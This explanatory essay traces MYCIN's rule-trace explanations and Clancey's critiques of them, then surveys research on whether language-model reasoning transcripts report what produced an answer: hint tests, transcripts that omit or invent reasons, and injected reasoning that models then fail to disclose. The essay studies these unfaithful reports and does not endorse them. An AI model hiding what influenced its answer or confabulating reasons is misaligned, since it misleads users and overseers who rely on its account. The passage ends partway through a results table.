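# Do language-model reasoning transcripts repeat the failure of expert-system rule traces?

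## What a rule trace was and what a reasoning transcript is

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge its builders collected from human experts. One of the best known, MYCIN, came from a Stanford University project in the 1970s. It advised physicians on which bacteria were likely to be causing an infection and which drugs to give. A physician who doubted the program could ask for an explanation, and MYCIN would print, in English, the if-then rules it was using. This kind of explanation, which lists the rules in the order the program used them, is called a rule trace.

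Language-model chatbots now often show a different kind of working, called a reasoning transcript. Before answering, the model writes text that goes over the problem, and the user can read that text or a shortened version of it.

MYCIN's builders came to see serious gaps in their rule traces, which left out, among other things, the strategy behind the steps and the reasons the rules were true. Reasoning transcripts might do better, since a model can write about anything, including strategy and reasons, or they might do worse, since their makers had purposes other than explanation in mind. Both guesses depend on how each kind of text is produced.

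### How MYCIN reached its advice

Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) explain in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* that a specimen may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but positive identification takes 24 to 48 hours or longer. Physicians therefore often have to choose a treatment before they know the organism. Davis and his colleagues wanted a program that could help at that point without being a "black box", and they give this as perhaps the main reason for building it from symbolic rules instead of relying on statistics alone.

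*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a short example, Rule 009: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and its shape is coccus (round), then there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN stored the rule as code in the programming language LISP. Every rule was assembled from a stock of about 60 building blocks, each with its own fill-in-the-blanks translation, so MYCIN could turn a rule into English without anyone writing an explanation for it.

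The .8 is a certainty factor. van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, describes these as numbers from −1 to 1 for the strength of belief in a fact, where 1 means certainly true and −1 certainly false. They resemble probabilities, loosely, but do not obey the same laws. To apply a rule, MYCIN took the certainty of its weakest condition and multiplied:

certainty of the conclusion = certainty factor of the rule × lowest certainty among its conditions

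Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives an example of a rule with a factor of 0.8 whose three conditions hold with certainties 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. MYCIN multiplied the factor by the lowest certainty, so the conclusion got 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the lowest certainty did not exceed 0.2, MYCIN did not apply the rule. When several rules supported the same conclusion, its certainty rose. In one consultation, the certainty that an organism was *E. coli* rose from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74 as three rules succeeded.

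MYCIN chose which rules to try by backward chaining, that is, by starting from a goal and looking for whatever would establish it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* has a toy version. The program has to find out about C. One rule reads "if B, then C", so it looks into B; another reads "if A, then B", so it looks into A, and there it needs data. (Forward chaining would start from A as a known fact and run toward C.)

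In a real consultation, the first goal came from Rule 092, which was essentially to work out the best drugs for any organism that required therapy. Shortliffe follows the chain from there to Rule 090, which ties the need for therapy to organisms associated with significant disease, and then to Rule 038, which treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a normally sterile site. No rule could infer the site of a culture, so MYCIN asked the physician. For most laboratory results, MYCIN instead asked first and tried to deduce them only if the physician did not know.

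### Asking WHY about J. Smith

Every question MYCIN displayed came from a rule it was testing, so printing that rule was an easy way to explain the question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how this practice began. Edward Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN for his doctoral dissertation, had added a command named RULE that displayed the current rule in LISP, to help with debugging. At their weekly meetings, the group agreed that an English version would be useful to a physician. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, turned RULE into WHY and added a companion command, HOW.

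Both commands read the history tree, a record that MYCIN built up during the consultation. Each node represented a goal and recorded how MYCIN had pursued it (by asking the user or trying rules) and, for each rule, whether it had succeeded or why it had failed. When testing a rule raised a subgoal, MYCIN added it one level down. In the fragment that Scott and colleagues show, the top node is the identity of an organism. Below it is the organism's category, because Rule 003 had a condition about the category. Below that is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, which MYCIN asked the physician in question 15.

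Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, prints a consultation that shows WHY at work. MYCIN has reached question 23, "Is J.Smith a compromised host?", meaning a patient whose defences against infection are weak, for instance through alcoholism or sickle-cell disease. In place of an answer the physician types WHY, and then types it twice more. In shortened wording, these are the replies:

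| Command | Goal that MYCIN printed | Rule that MYCIN printed |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | Find out whether J. Smith is immunosuppressed | Rule 343: if J. Smith is not a compromised host, then definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed |
| WHY | Find out whether J. Smith has received corticosteroids | Rule 395: if J. Smith is not immunosuppressed, then definitely (1.0) no corticosteroids |
| WHY | Find out which organisms are causing the infection | Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, the evidence only circumstantial, the type bacterial, and the patient on corticosteroids, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (.4) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2), among others |

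Clancey explains that WHY had one fixed meaning inside the program: which rule contains this goal, and which goal does that rule draw a conclusion about? Repeating WHY applied the same question one level further up the tree. The last reply also separated what MYCIN had already established (meningitis, bacterial, circumstantial evidence only) from what it had yet to determine (steroids).

The physician then answered question 23 with NO, and the inferences followed in reverse order. J. Smith was not a compromised host, so he was not immunosuppressed and therefore not on corticosteroids, and Rule 543 failed on its fourth clause. The session included no direct question about steroids, but afterward a physician could ask the program about this in English. To "Did you consider whether the patient was receiving steroids?" it replied that Rule 543 could have used the fact, but that clause 4 was already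 false. A further question brought up Rule 395 and question 23, on which that rule depended.

The HOW command went down the tree. After any WHY, the physician could pick a numbered line of the reply and ask how MYCIN had arrived at it. Scott and colleagues print another consultation in which HOW 1.3 brought up Rule 027, the source of the conclusion that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, and HOW 1.1 brought the reply "You said so", with the number of the question. For J. Smith, the same command would have shown the basis for MYCIN's finding that the meningitis was bacterial.

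A physician could also take larger steps by using WHY 3 to request an explanation covering about a third of the distance from the current goal to the top one. Davis and colleagues measured that distance by −log(CF), where CF is a rule's certainty factor, so a definite rule added nothing and weaker rules added more. They call the measure imperfect. Rules 343 and 395 both have a certainty factor of 1, so all the distance between question 23 and the organisms comes from Rule 543. Asking for larger steps would in effect have meant asking to skip the two definitional rules.

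Davis and colleagues concede that they cannot prove a list of rules counts as an explanation, but they offer reasons to think it plausible. Experts had supplied the rules while trying to set down their own knowledge, so the rules should break the problem into pieces of a size that other physicians find natural. Arguing from "if A, then B" is familiar to everyone. The program's explanation facility had also passed what they considered the most basic test, because asking the program what it had done was now easier than tracing through its code by hand. That last reason applies to programmers, and a physician treating a patient may want something else.

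The great advantage of a rule trace was that, barring a bug, it could hardly be wrong about which rules had led to the advice. The part of MYCIN that printed the rules read the same rules, and the same record of their use, as the part that gave the advice. Davis and colleagues mention one exception. To answer HOW questions about branches that the program had not yet explored, they wrote special code to simulate the consultation.

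### Why reasoning models write before they answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights, with no rule base or history tree. It produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text so far, including the user's question and what the model has already written. Writing before answering can help because an intermediate result, once written down, becomes input for the next step, like a carried digit noted in long addition. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before answering.

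The training recipe that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows the purpose of a reasoning transcript. DeepSeek first trained a version named R1-Zero, without giving it any human-written reasoning to copy. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reproduces the model's standing instruction, which describes an assistant that thinks about the problem first and then provides the answer, with each part between its own pair of markers. The model attempted each question several times, an automatic procedure scored the attempts, and training adjusted the model's weights to make the attempts that scored better than the others more likely. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the scores depended on whether the final answer was right (it matched the known answer, or the code ran properly) and whether the markers were in place.

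This scheme does not grade the reasoning between the markers, so clear and muddled reasoning earn the same reward if they lead to the same answer in the same format. The teaching text *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how the responses nevertheless grew longer and the final answers improved as training went on. The reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages.

DeepSeek dealt with this in the finished model, R1, by adding thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that encouraging one language made the reasoning more readable but lowered the model's performance. However, people can follow a text without learning from it why the model reached its answer. The same analysis argues that seeing a model's reasoning builds users' confidence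 and aids explainability. That may be true, but checking it takes experiments with readers.

MYCIN's builders chose rules partly because a program could show them to a physician. They then had to make those rules produce good advice.

### What the user gets to see

Users may see a model's reasoning in three forms, depending on the product. A raw transcript is the exact text the model wrote before answering. A transcript summary is a shorter version of the raw transcript, shown in its place. An after-the-fact explanation is one the model writes after answering, without using the transcript.

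Suppose a physician gives an assistant the facts of J. Smith's case and asks which organisms the treatment should cover. The transcript below is an invention, there only to show the form:

> The patient has bacterial meningitis and no organism has been identified yet, so I have to rely on circumstantial evidence. I'll start with the common causes, pneumococcus and meningococcus. Should I consider others? Corticosteroids would weaken the patient's immune response and make E. coli or Klebsiella more of a worry. I see nothing about steroids in the notes. Wait, according to the notes, the patient is not a compromised host, so steroids are unlikely. I'll stay with the common causes and mention E. coli as a remote possibility.

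A summary of the transcript, also invented, might read: "Checked whether steroid treatment called for a wider list of organisms and decided that it did not." Suppose the physician later types "why not E. coli?" and the model replies without access to its transcript. Its after-the-fact explanation might be that *E. coli* meningitis is unusual in adults with normal immune defences. That explanation is medically sensible, but it could be true of the disease without showing how the model reached its answer.

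The invented transcript and the rule trace cover much the same facts, but the transcript has no certainty factors. It backtracks once, at "Wait", and it gives a reason for linking steroids with *E. coli*, which Rule 543 does not. It also appears all at once, whereas MYCIN showed one rule per request. Because the transcript is invented, little of this is evidence about real transcripts.

Real transcripts do differ from rule traces in how the text relates to the answer. When MYCIN cited Rule 395, it had run that rule and dropped Rule 543 as a result. When a raw transcript contains the sentence "Then steroids are unlikely", that sentence was among the inputs to the answer, but the model may have used it heavily or hardly at all. Nobody can tell by reading whether deleting it would change the answer. A summary adds further uncertainty because it may omit the sentence that mattered, and an after-the-fact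 explanation was never an input to the answer.

### Faithfulness, overreliance and calibration

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer. Overreliance means that the reader accepts a system's answer when it is wrong. Calibration is the match between the reader's confidence and how often the reader is right. For example, a physician who feels 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred diagnoses is well calibrated if about eighty of them are right.

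An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a physician could read the exact rules that produced a bad recommendation and still follow it. A physician could also read a rationale unrelated to how the system reached its answer, find it unconvincing, and wait for the culture results.

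## What expert-system research found wrong with rule traces

Davis and his colleagues expected MYCIN's rules to make sense to other physicians because experts had supplied them. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, reasoned further that if the rules held medical knowledge in pieces of a natural size, a program should be able to use them to teach medical students. He worked on such a program, GUIDON, which used MYCIN's rules and explanation facility in tutorial sessions.

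Clancey had expected the job to be plain engineering, since the explanation facility already worked, and he was surprised by how little it could help a student. GUIDON could show a student Rule 543, which links corticosteroids with *E. coli* meningitis, but it could not explain why the link holds or why MYCIN considered steroids at that point in the case, because nobody had stored that knowledge. Davis had pointed out both gaps in 1976. Most of Clancey's evidence comes from the rule base, which he analyzed over many hours with the people who had written it.

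### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Clancey divides the knowledge missing from Rule 543 into support, structure and strategy. Support is the justification for the rule, which is that steroids weaken the immune response and so leave the patient vulnerable to Enterobacteriaceae. This family of bacteria, which includes *E. coli*, normally lives in the body.

Structure is the set of classifications that connect rules to one another. For example, a patient taking steroids is one kind of compromised host. *E. coli* is a gram-negative rod, and gram-negative rods are among the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's knowledge base contained no such classifications and, according to Clancey, did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

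Strategy is the plan for ordering goals and hypotheses. The strategy behind Rule 543 is to look for anything about the patient that should widen the list of possible diagnoses. It isn't specific to any organism or drug, so it would work for other diseases too.

A physician who typed WHY at question 23, about whether J. Smith was a compromised host, might have wanted to know how MYCIN would use the answer, why steroids would matter in meningitis, or why the question came up before some other one. MYCIN printed a rule in every case, and the rule explained only how the answer would be used.

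Clancey thinks some rules can be explained just by pointing out that they rest on a definition, on the identifying properties of a class of organisms, or on a fact about the world, as with the rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Rules that rest on a cause are harder to explain because they leave out the process in the body that connects the "if" with the "then".

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's main example of a causal rule is the one against prescribing tetracycline (an antibiotic) to patients less than 8 years old. The rule had bothered him almost from his arrival. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but didn't see why the rule was correct. In April 1975 he wrote an essay asking why it was so difficult to understand.

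The answer is that the drug settles in developing bones, through a chemical process known as chelation, and blackens the permanent teeth. Clancey writes the reasoning out as a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → chelation of the drug in growing bones → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change in the body → don't give the drug

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children contained only the condition and the conclusion, not the reason, which is that the drug can stain developing teeth. A trace that printed the rule would have been perfectly faithful, but a physician could not have told from it when to break the rule. Clancey points out that tetracycline will not kill the child but the infection might, so a physician who knows the rule is meant to protect teeth can decide to accept the stains.

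He gives a second example of why justifications are useful. *Coccidioides* meningitis once appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area, where patients were normally expected to have it only if they had travelled to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organisms to them. A physician who understands how the disease spreads can account for such a case, but MYCIN's rules could not.

The chain has no natural end at which an explanation should stop. Someone could ask which molecules take part in the chelation, and a few more questions would lead to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thinks most people are satisfied once they hear about the teeth, because they already know why one would avoid a drug that stains them. On his account, an explanation has to reach something the listener already understands, so its proper length depends on the listener and the purpose.

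Explaining a rule often takes more general ideas rather than finer detail. Another MYCIN rule links a white blood cell count below 2.5 units directly to *E. coli* and two other organisms. Clancey explains this link through five broader ideas. The low count is leukopenia (a shortage of white cells), which is a form of immunosuppression. Immunosuppression makes the patient a compromised host, who is prone to infection by organisms already in the body. These are typically gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae.

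A small demonstration program printed similar justifications for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules about bacterial meningitis, after someone had restated the rules' data by hand as steps in an infection. For the rule that connects alcoholism with *Diplococcus*, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that an alcoholic patient is a compromised host. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

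### Experts who could not give the reasons

The builders asked physicians to justify rules that the physicians believed and followed. Clancey reports that the physicians "very often" could not explain why the rules were correct, though he gives no exact figure. Others gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that he concluded they were not describing steps they consciously took. The middle of the chain stays the same from one patient to the next, so an experienced physician doesn't need to go through it each time.

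Even if MYCIN had copied the physicians' thinking exactly and printed all of it, stained teeth would not have appeared in the trace, because the physicians did not think about teeth when they chose a drug. A justification is more than a record of the reasoning, so somebody has to know it and add it to the system.

A satisfying justification can also be false. For a long time, medical students learned that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. According to Clancey, biological research has discredited this explanation, but it remains a good way to remember the rule.

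He also considers whether MYCIN should have reasoned through the causes, which would have put them in the trace, and mostly thinks it should not have. A physician usually cannot observe how bacteria entered the body and infers it from the diagnosis, so a program that tried to establish the point of entry first would get stuck. Experts do use causal knowledge to check a diagnosis or when something looks odd (a mouth bacterium in the heart raises the question of recent dental work). If that is right, it will be hard to write a single set of rules that both reaches a diagnosis efficiently and explains it well.

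In 1993 Clancey kept the framework but had changed his mind about support, the justification for a rule. He had once treated a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now held that people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, and that builders should instead record what went wrong with the earlier version of the model and why they changed it.

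### Why one question came before another

In one consultation that Clancey prints, MYCIN asks whether the patient has ever had surgery, and then neurosurgery. It then asks about crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient caught the meningitis in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. Apart from small runs such as surgery and neurosurgery, the questions followed no plan, though a student watching would naturally look for one. MYCIN took the rules about possible organisms in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which the builders had typed in the rules.

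MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls "fixed, but completely arbitrary". It considered alcoholism before steroids because the rule about alcoholics was Rule 535 and the rule about steroids was Rule 543. It also went through all the rules about kinds of meningitis by number, rather than choosing to investigate bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis. The numbers reflected the order in which the rules were entered, so a truthful explanation of why MYCIN considered one hypothesis first would have cited that order.

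The rule's author, by contrast, chose the order of clauses *within* a rule for a reason. Rule 543 mentions meningitis in its first clause and bacteria in its third, so MYCIN had to establish that the patient had meningitis before determining what kind. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, which spared the physician a question about a child's drinking. Clancey describes a clause like the age check as a screen. The author included it to prevent a silly question and included the alcoholism clause as medical evidence, but MYCIN stored both as conditions and could not distinguish them.

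Clause order also hid a larger plan. Clancey recovered it by drawing the rules as a tree under the top goal and noting the order in which MYCIN settled each goal. MYCIN first determined whether there was an infection, and then whether it was bacteremia, cystitis or meningitis. Next it determined whether any cultures were contaminated, whether the good ones showed significant growth, and what the organism was. In a second pass, for meningitis, it determined whether the infection was bacterial and which bacteria the treatment should cover.

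MYCIN pursued its goals in a sensible order, from the general to the specific, and Clancey notes that teachers explain this kind of plan to students. But MYCIN contained no statement of the plan that it could print, so a physician who repeatedly asked WHY would see the goals but not the reason for their order.

Davis had invented a partial solution, meta-rules, which set the order in which to use other rules. One meta-rule for pelvic abscesses favoured trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. It followed the principle of considering common causes first but did not state that principle, so a physician reading a printout of it would still have had to work out the reason for the order. Clancey instead rebuilt the rule base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored strategy separately from medical facts.

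Even a full printout of MYCIN's strategy might have seemed strange to a physician. In the research Clancey cites, physicians settle on a hypothesis and ask questions that would confirm it, whereas MYCIN tried every rule relevant to its current goal. An accurate report of a program's strategy can therefore still teach a student a poor way to work.

### What physicians said they wanted

Clancey was looking at explanations from the point of view of a teacher, and practising physicians might have had other needs. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, a survey that first appeared in 1981, asked them. The questionnaire contained 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do. Physicians rated each one on a scale that ran from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the average ratings from 146 physicians:

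| The program should… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| be able to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

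The physicians ranked explanation first of all 15, well ahead of freedom from error. They apparently expected a program to be wrong sometimes, as a colleague would be, and wanted to know the reasons for its answers.

Of the 146 people in the sample, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated local physicians, and they made up the 41 per cent who replied out of 149 contacted. The sample was therefore not a cross-section of American medicine. Teach and Shortliffe say they cannot generalize with certainty to the whole country, although they later say they see no reason to expect very different results from a national survey. The groups in the sample gave similar ratings to what a program should do. When half the people on the course filled in the questionnaire again afterward, their average demand had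 risen from 0.44 to 0.72, with the order of importance unchanged. Researchers who built such systems taught the course, which may have contributed to the rise.

A bigger limitation for the question of rule traces is that the survey's statement about explanation did not specify what kind. A physician who wanted to see the rules and a physician who wanted to hear about the stained teeth would both have agreed with it. The survey is good evidence that these physicians cared about explanation, but it doesn't show whether MYCIN's explanations would have satisfied them.

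Teach and Shortliffe also recommend that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", and preferably adapt the explanation to what the user knows. It seems right to make explanations understandable and adapt them to the user, but persuasiveness is a more doubtful aim, because a persuasive explanation of bad advice does harm.

### Leaving the user to catch the errors

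David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre, raised a similar concern in his 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*. He described a hypothetical computer consultant and let readers decide how closely real systems resembled it. The machine asks for data and offers a solution, perhaps with an explanation, and the person accepts or overrides the solution. The person is left to collect data for the machine and filter out its bad answers.

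The person also remains responsible for the outcome. Woods fears that users will either always find a reason to reject the machine's advice or give up their own judgement because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious for them. He admits that very little was known about how well people filter a machine's solutions, or about how different kinds of explanation affect them.

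He does suggest measuring it with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a count of accepted answers combines. Sensitivity is the person's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the response criterion is the amount of evidence the person needs before accepting a solution. An explanation has to raise sensitivity to help people judge solutions. If it only lowers the criterion, people accept more solutions of both kinds, correct and incorrect.

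Numbers can mislead in the same way. Woods notes that the likelihoods in such systems often give only a ranking, yet the screen presents them as though the sizes of the gaps between them were meaningful. Clancey explains that MYCIN's certainty factors in causal rules generally mixed probability with the costs and benefits of treatment, so a factor also expressed how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing drugs. The .4 beside *E. coli* in Rule 543 may therefore partly reflect the danger of leaving *E. coli* untreated. The trace did not show this, so a physician could mistake the number for a rough probability.

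Woods had also heard developers of commercial systems worry that a competitor could collect enough rule traces to build a comparable product. His later paper with Emilie Roth and K. B. Bennett, *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (1987), turned from the hypothetical consultant to technicians working with a troubleshooting expert system.

### The five parts of the rule-trace failure

The complaints fall into five groups, not all supported by the same kind of evidence. In the table, "builders' experience" means what people found when they built MYCIN or tried to reuse its rules.

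| Part | The complaint | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing strategy | The trace does not show why a goal or question came when it did | Builders' experience |
| Missing justification | The trace does not show why a rule is true | Builders' experience |
| Excess detail | The trace prints clauses and rules that carry no medical evidence | Builders' experience and argument |
| A fixed reply to every question | The program reads each question in one way and ignores who is asking | Builders' experience and argument |
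| No help in judging the advice | The trace does not help the user tell good advice from bad | Argument |

The physician survey makes all five matter more, since explanation was what those physicians wanted most, but it does not test any of them.

The first two parts are the best supported, because anyone could check MYCIN's rule base and see that it contains neither the strategy nor the justification.

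The evidence that rule traces gave too much detail starts with the rules themselves. The first three of Rule 543's four clauses only establish context. Clancey found that the vast majority of MYCIN's rules had a single clause left once he removed those that set the context or screened out questions. Southwick (1991) adds in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of explanation in expert systems, that most such systems also contained rules for internal bookkeeping, which appeared in the explanations too. J. Smith's physician had to read two definitional rules before reaching anything about steroids.

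Whether this is too much detail depends on the reader. A programmer looking for a bug would want every clause. Clancey's and Southwick's work suggests that physicians would probably find the traces cluttered, but they did not measure how much the clutter slowed or confused them.

MYCIN answered several kinds of question, so "a fixed reply to every question" is too strong a description. But it always interpreted each command the same way, and someone who typed WHY and meant "why would steroids matter?" still got a rule. Southwick complains that such systems give all users the same answer, so that a novice receives what the system's designer would. That complaint follows directly from MYCIN's fixed interpretation of commands.

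Southwick argues that some explanations leave users content with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. He proposes judging an explanation by whether it enables users to act on the conclusion or refute it. The test is reasonable, but he offers no results from applying it.

Rule traces would surely have helped physicians catch some false facts and bad inferences about a patient. If J. Smith's physician had known of a recent course of steroids, for example, Rule 395 in the trace would have shown where the program wrongly ruled them out. Traces gave much less help in deciding whether a sound rule should apply to an unusual patient, such as the child with a dangerous infection and no safer drug than tetracycline.

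In 1993 Clancey wrote that, with hindsight, he would have given MYCIN to medical students before building GUIDON. He would have shown them what it could do, then challenged them to defeat it by choosing new cases from the clinic and explaining why the program failed on them. He meant this as a way of teaching, but it would also have tested how much MYCIN's explanations helped a reader find its mistakes.

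## Tests of whether transcripts report what produced the answer

Critics complained that rule traces left things out and gave little help, but not that MYCIN had printed rules it had not used. Barring a bug, the rules in a trace were the ones that had led to the advice.

A reasoning transcript is not guaranteed to report what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to an answer, one from the user's prompt through the transcript and one directly from the prompt. For a transcript to be faithful, it must contain the information the answer depends on, no relevant information may take the direct route, and the text must help cause the answer. A transcript can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, it might agree perfectly with an answer it did not help produce.

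MYCIN's traces met all three almost automatically, because the program could reach its advice only through the rules they printed. Researchers test what produced a language model's answer by changing something in the prompt or the transcript and observing what happens to the rest.

### The hint test

The most common test adds a hint to the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a typical version. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the answer changes to that option, the researcher concludes that the hint influenced it. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the transcript to see whether it acknowledges the hint. The score is a fraction:

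acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose transcript acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Suppose an assistant names pneumococcus as the likely cause of J. Smith's meningitis. The physician asks again, adding that a colleague suspects *E. coli*, and the assistant now names *E. coli*. If the new transcript discusses only the patient's immune defences, the physician will wrongly think that medical facts, rather than the colleague's opinion, changed the answer.

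Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using models that wrote out their steps but had no special training in reasoning. In one version, described by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, they arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. ("Chain of thought" is the usual research term for a transcript's reasoning.) GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. The written reasoning supported the wrong answers and never mentioned the position. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains the reasoning behind the design. If none of the transcripts mentions the position, the researcher can treat the transcripts as roughly constant, so something other than the text must have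 changed the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of the study, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard sets of exam-style questions. The six kinds of hint ranged from innocent ones, such as the user's own guess, to plainly improper ones, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a model appeared to have relied on the hint, Claude's transcript mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. Young adds that transcripts that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length did not indicate completeness in that study.

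Young later ran the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, the newest of them from early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ran from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint mattered a good deal, and so did the method of judging:

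| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Acknowledged, by keyword search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
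| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The figures in the last column come from a procedure that accepted any transcript containing a telltale phrase, such as "professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the transcript depended on the hint to reach its answer. The gap for the professor hint suggests that nearly all the transcripts mentioned the professor, but many then gave other grounds for the answer. A physician reading such a transcript could reasonably conclude that the colleague's opinion had been considered and set aside.

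DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, against 39 per cent in Chen's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. Because the results depend so much on the wording and the judge, we can't use these percentages to estimate how often transcripts leave out something important in ordinary use, though such omissions occurred in every model Young tested.

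The rates were higher for hints that involved breaking rules than for social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This pattern is more reassuring for someone looking for cheating than for J. Smith's physician, whose colleague has offered an honest guess.

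People who read only the final answer learn even less about what produced it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found words about the hint in about 87.5 per cent of transcripts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### Omissions and inventions

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats every omission as a false report. A neural network carries out many computations at once, so a transcript that describes them in a sequence of sentences will inevitably leave some out.

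They first repeated the hint test on three small models and got the usual poor result, with at least 80 per cent of influenced answers failing. They then replaced each failed transcript with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the transcript had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint. The answer changed for more than 20 per cent of the failed transcripts in many settings, and for 60 per cent in one.

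Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 transcripts for each question instead of one. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma-3-4b had close to a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts that ended in the hinted answer. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent. When the hint was in the metadata or was marked by black squares beside an answer, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for the professor hint as a sign that many transcripts are incomplete rather than untrue. That seems fair, but a user normally gets one transcript and cannot know what the other 15 would have contained.

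A hint can also affect the answer through a transcript that never mentions it. The colleague's suspicion of *E. coli* might lead the assistant to write a paragraph about weak immune defences, which might then change the answer. The paragraph would accurately describe part of the process but omit where the idea came from. MYCIN similarly printed its tetracycline rule accurately without giving the reason behind it.

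Some transcripts, however, contain false statements. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote several steps of spurious arithmetic ending in 4, and an analysis of its internal workings found that those steps had little effect on the answer.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) has a stranger example. The experimenters asked a small model for a haiku about a quark while altering its internal state to push it toward the concept "antibiotic". According to the model's transcript, the user had first asked about a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics. The user had made no such correction, but the model wrote a haiku about antibiotics. A longer transcript would not have fixed this. The example shows that a transcript can describe events that never happened, but it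 doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where nobody alters the model's internal state.

### Writing into the transcript

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed the transcript but not the question. They asked three models for 50 lists, each chosen because one item nearly always appeared in it. Einstein, for example, nearly always appeared in the list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century.

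In a method they call Thought Injection, researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, worded as the model's own decision to leave Einstein out of its answer, and let the model continue from there. Some insertions gave an extreme reason (hatred of humans) and others a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). The researchers then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein and counted how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

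| Model | Usual item in the list, no insertion (%) | With extreme reason (%) | With plausible reason (%) | Extreme reason disclosed (%) | Plausible reason disclosed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
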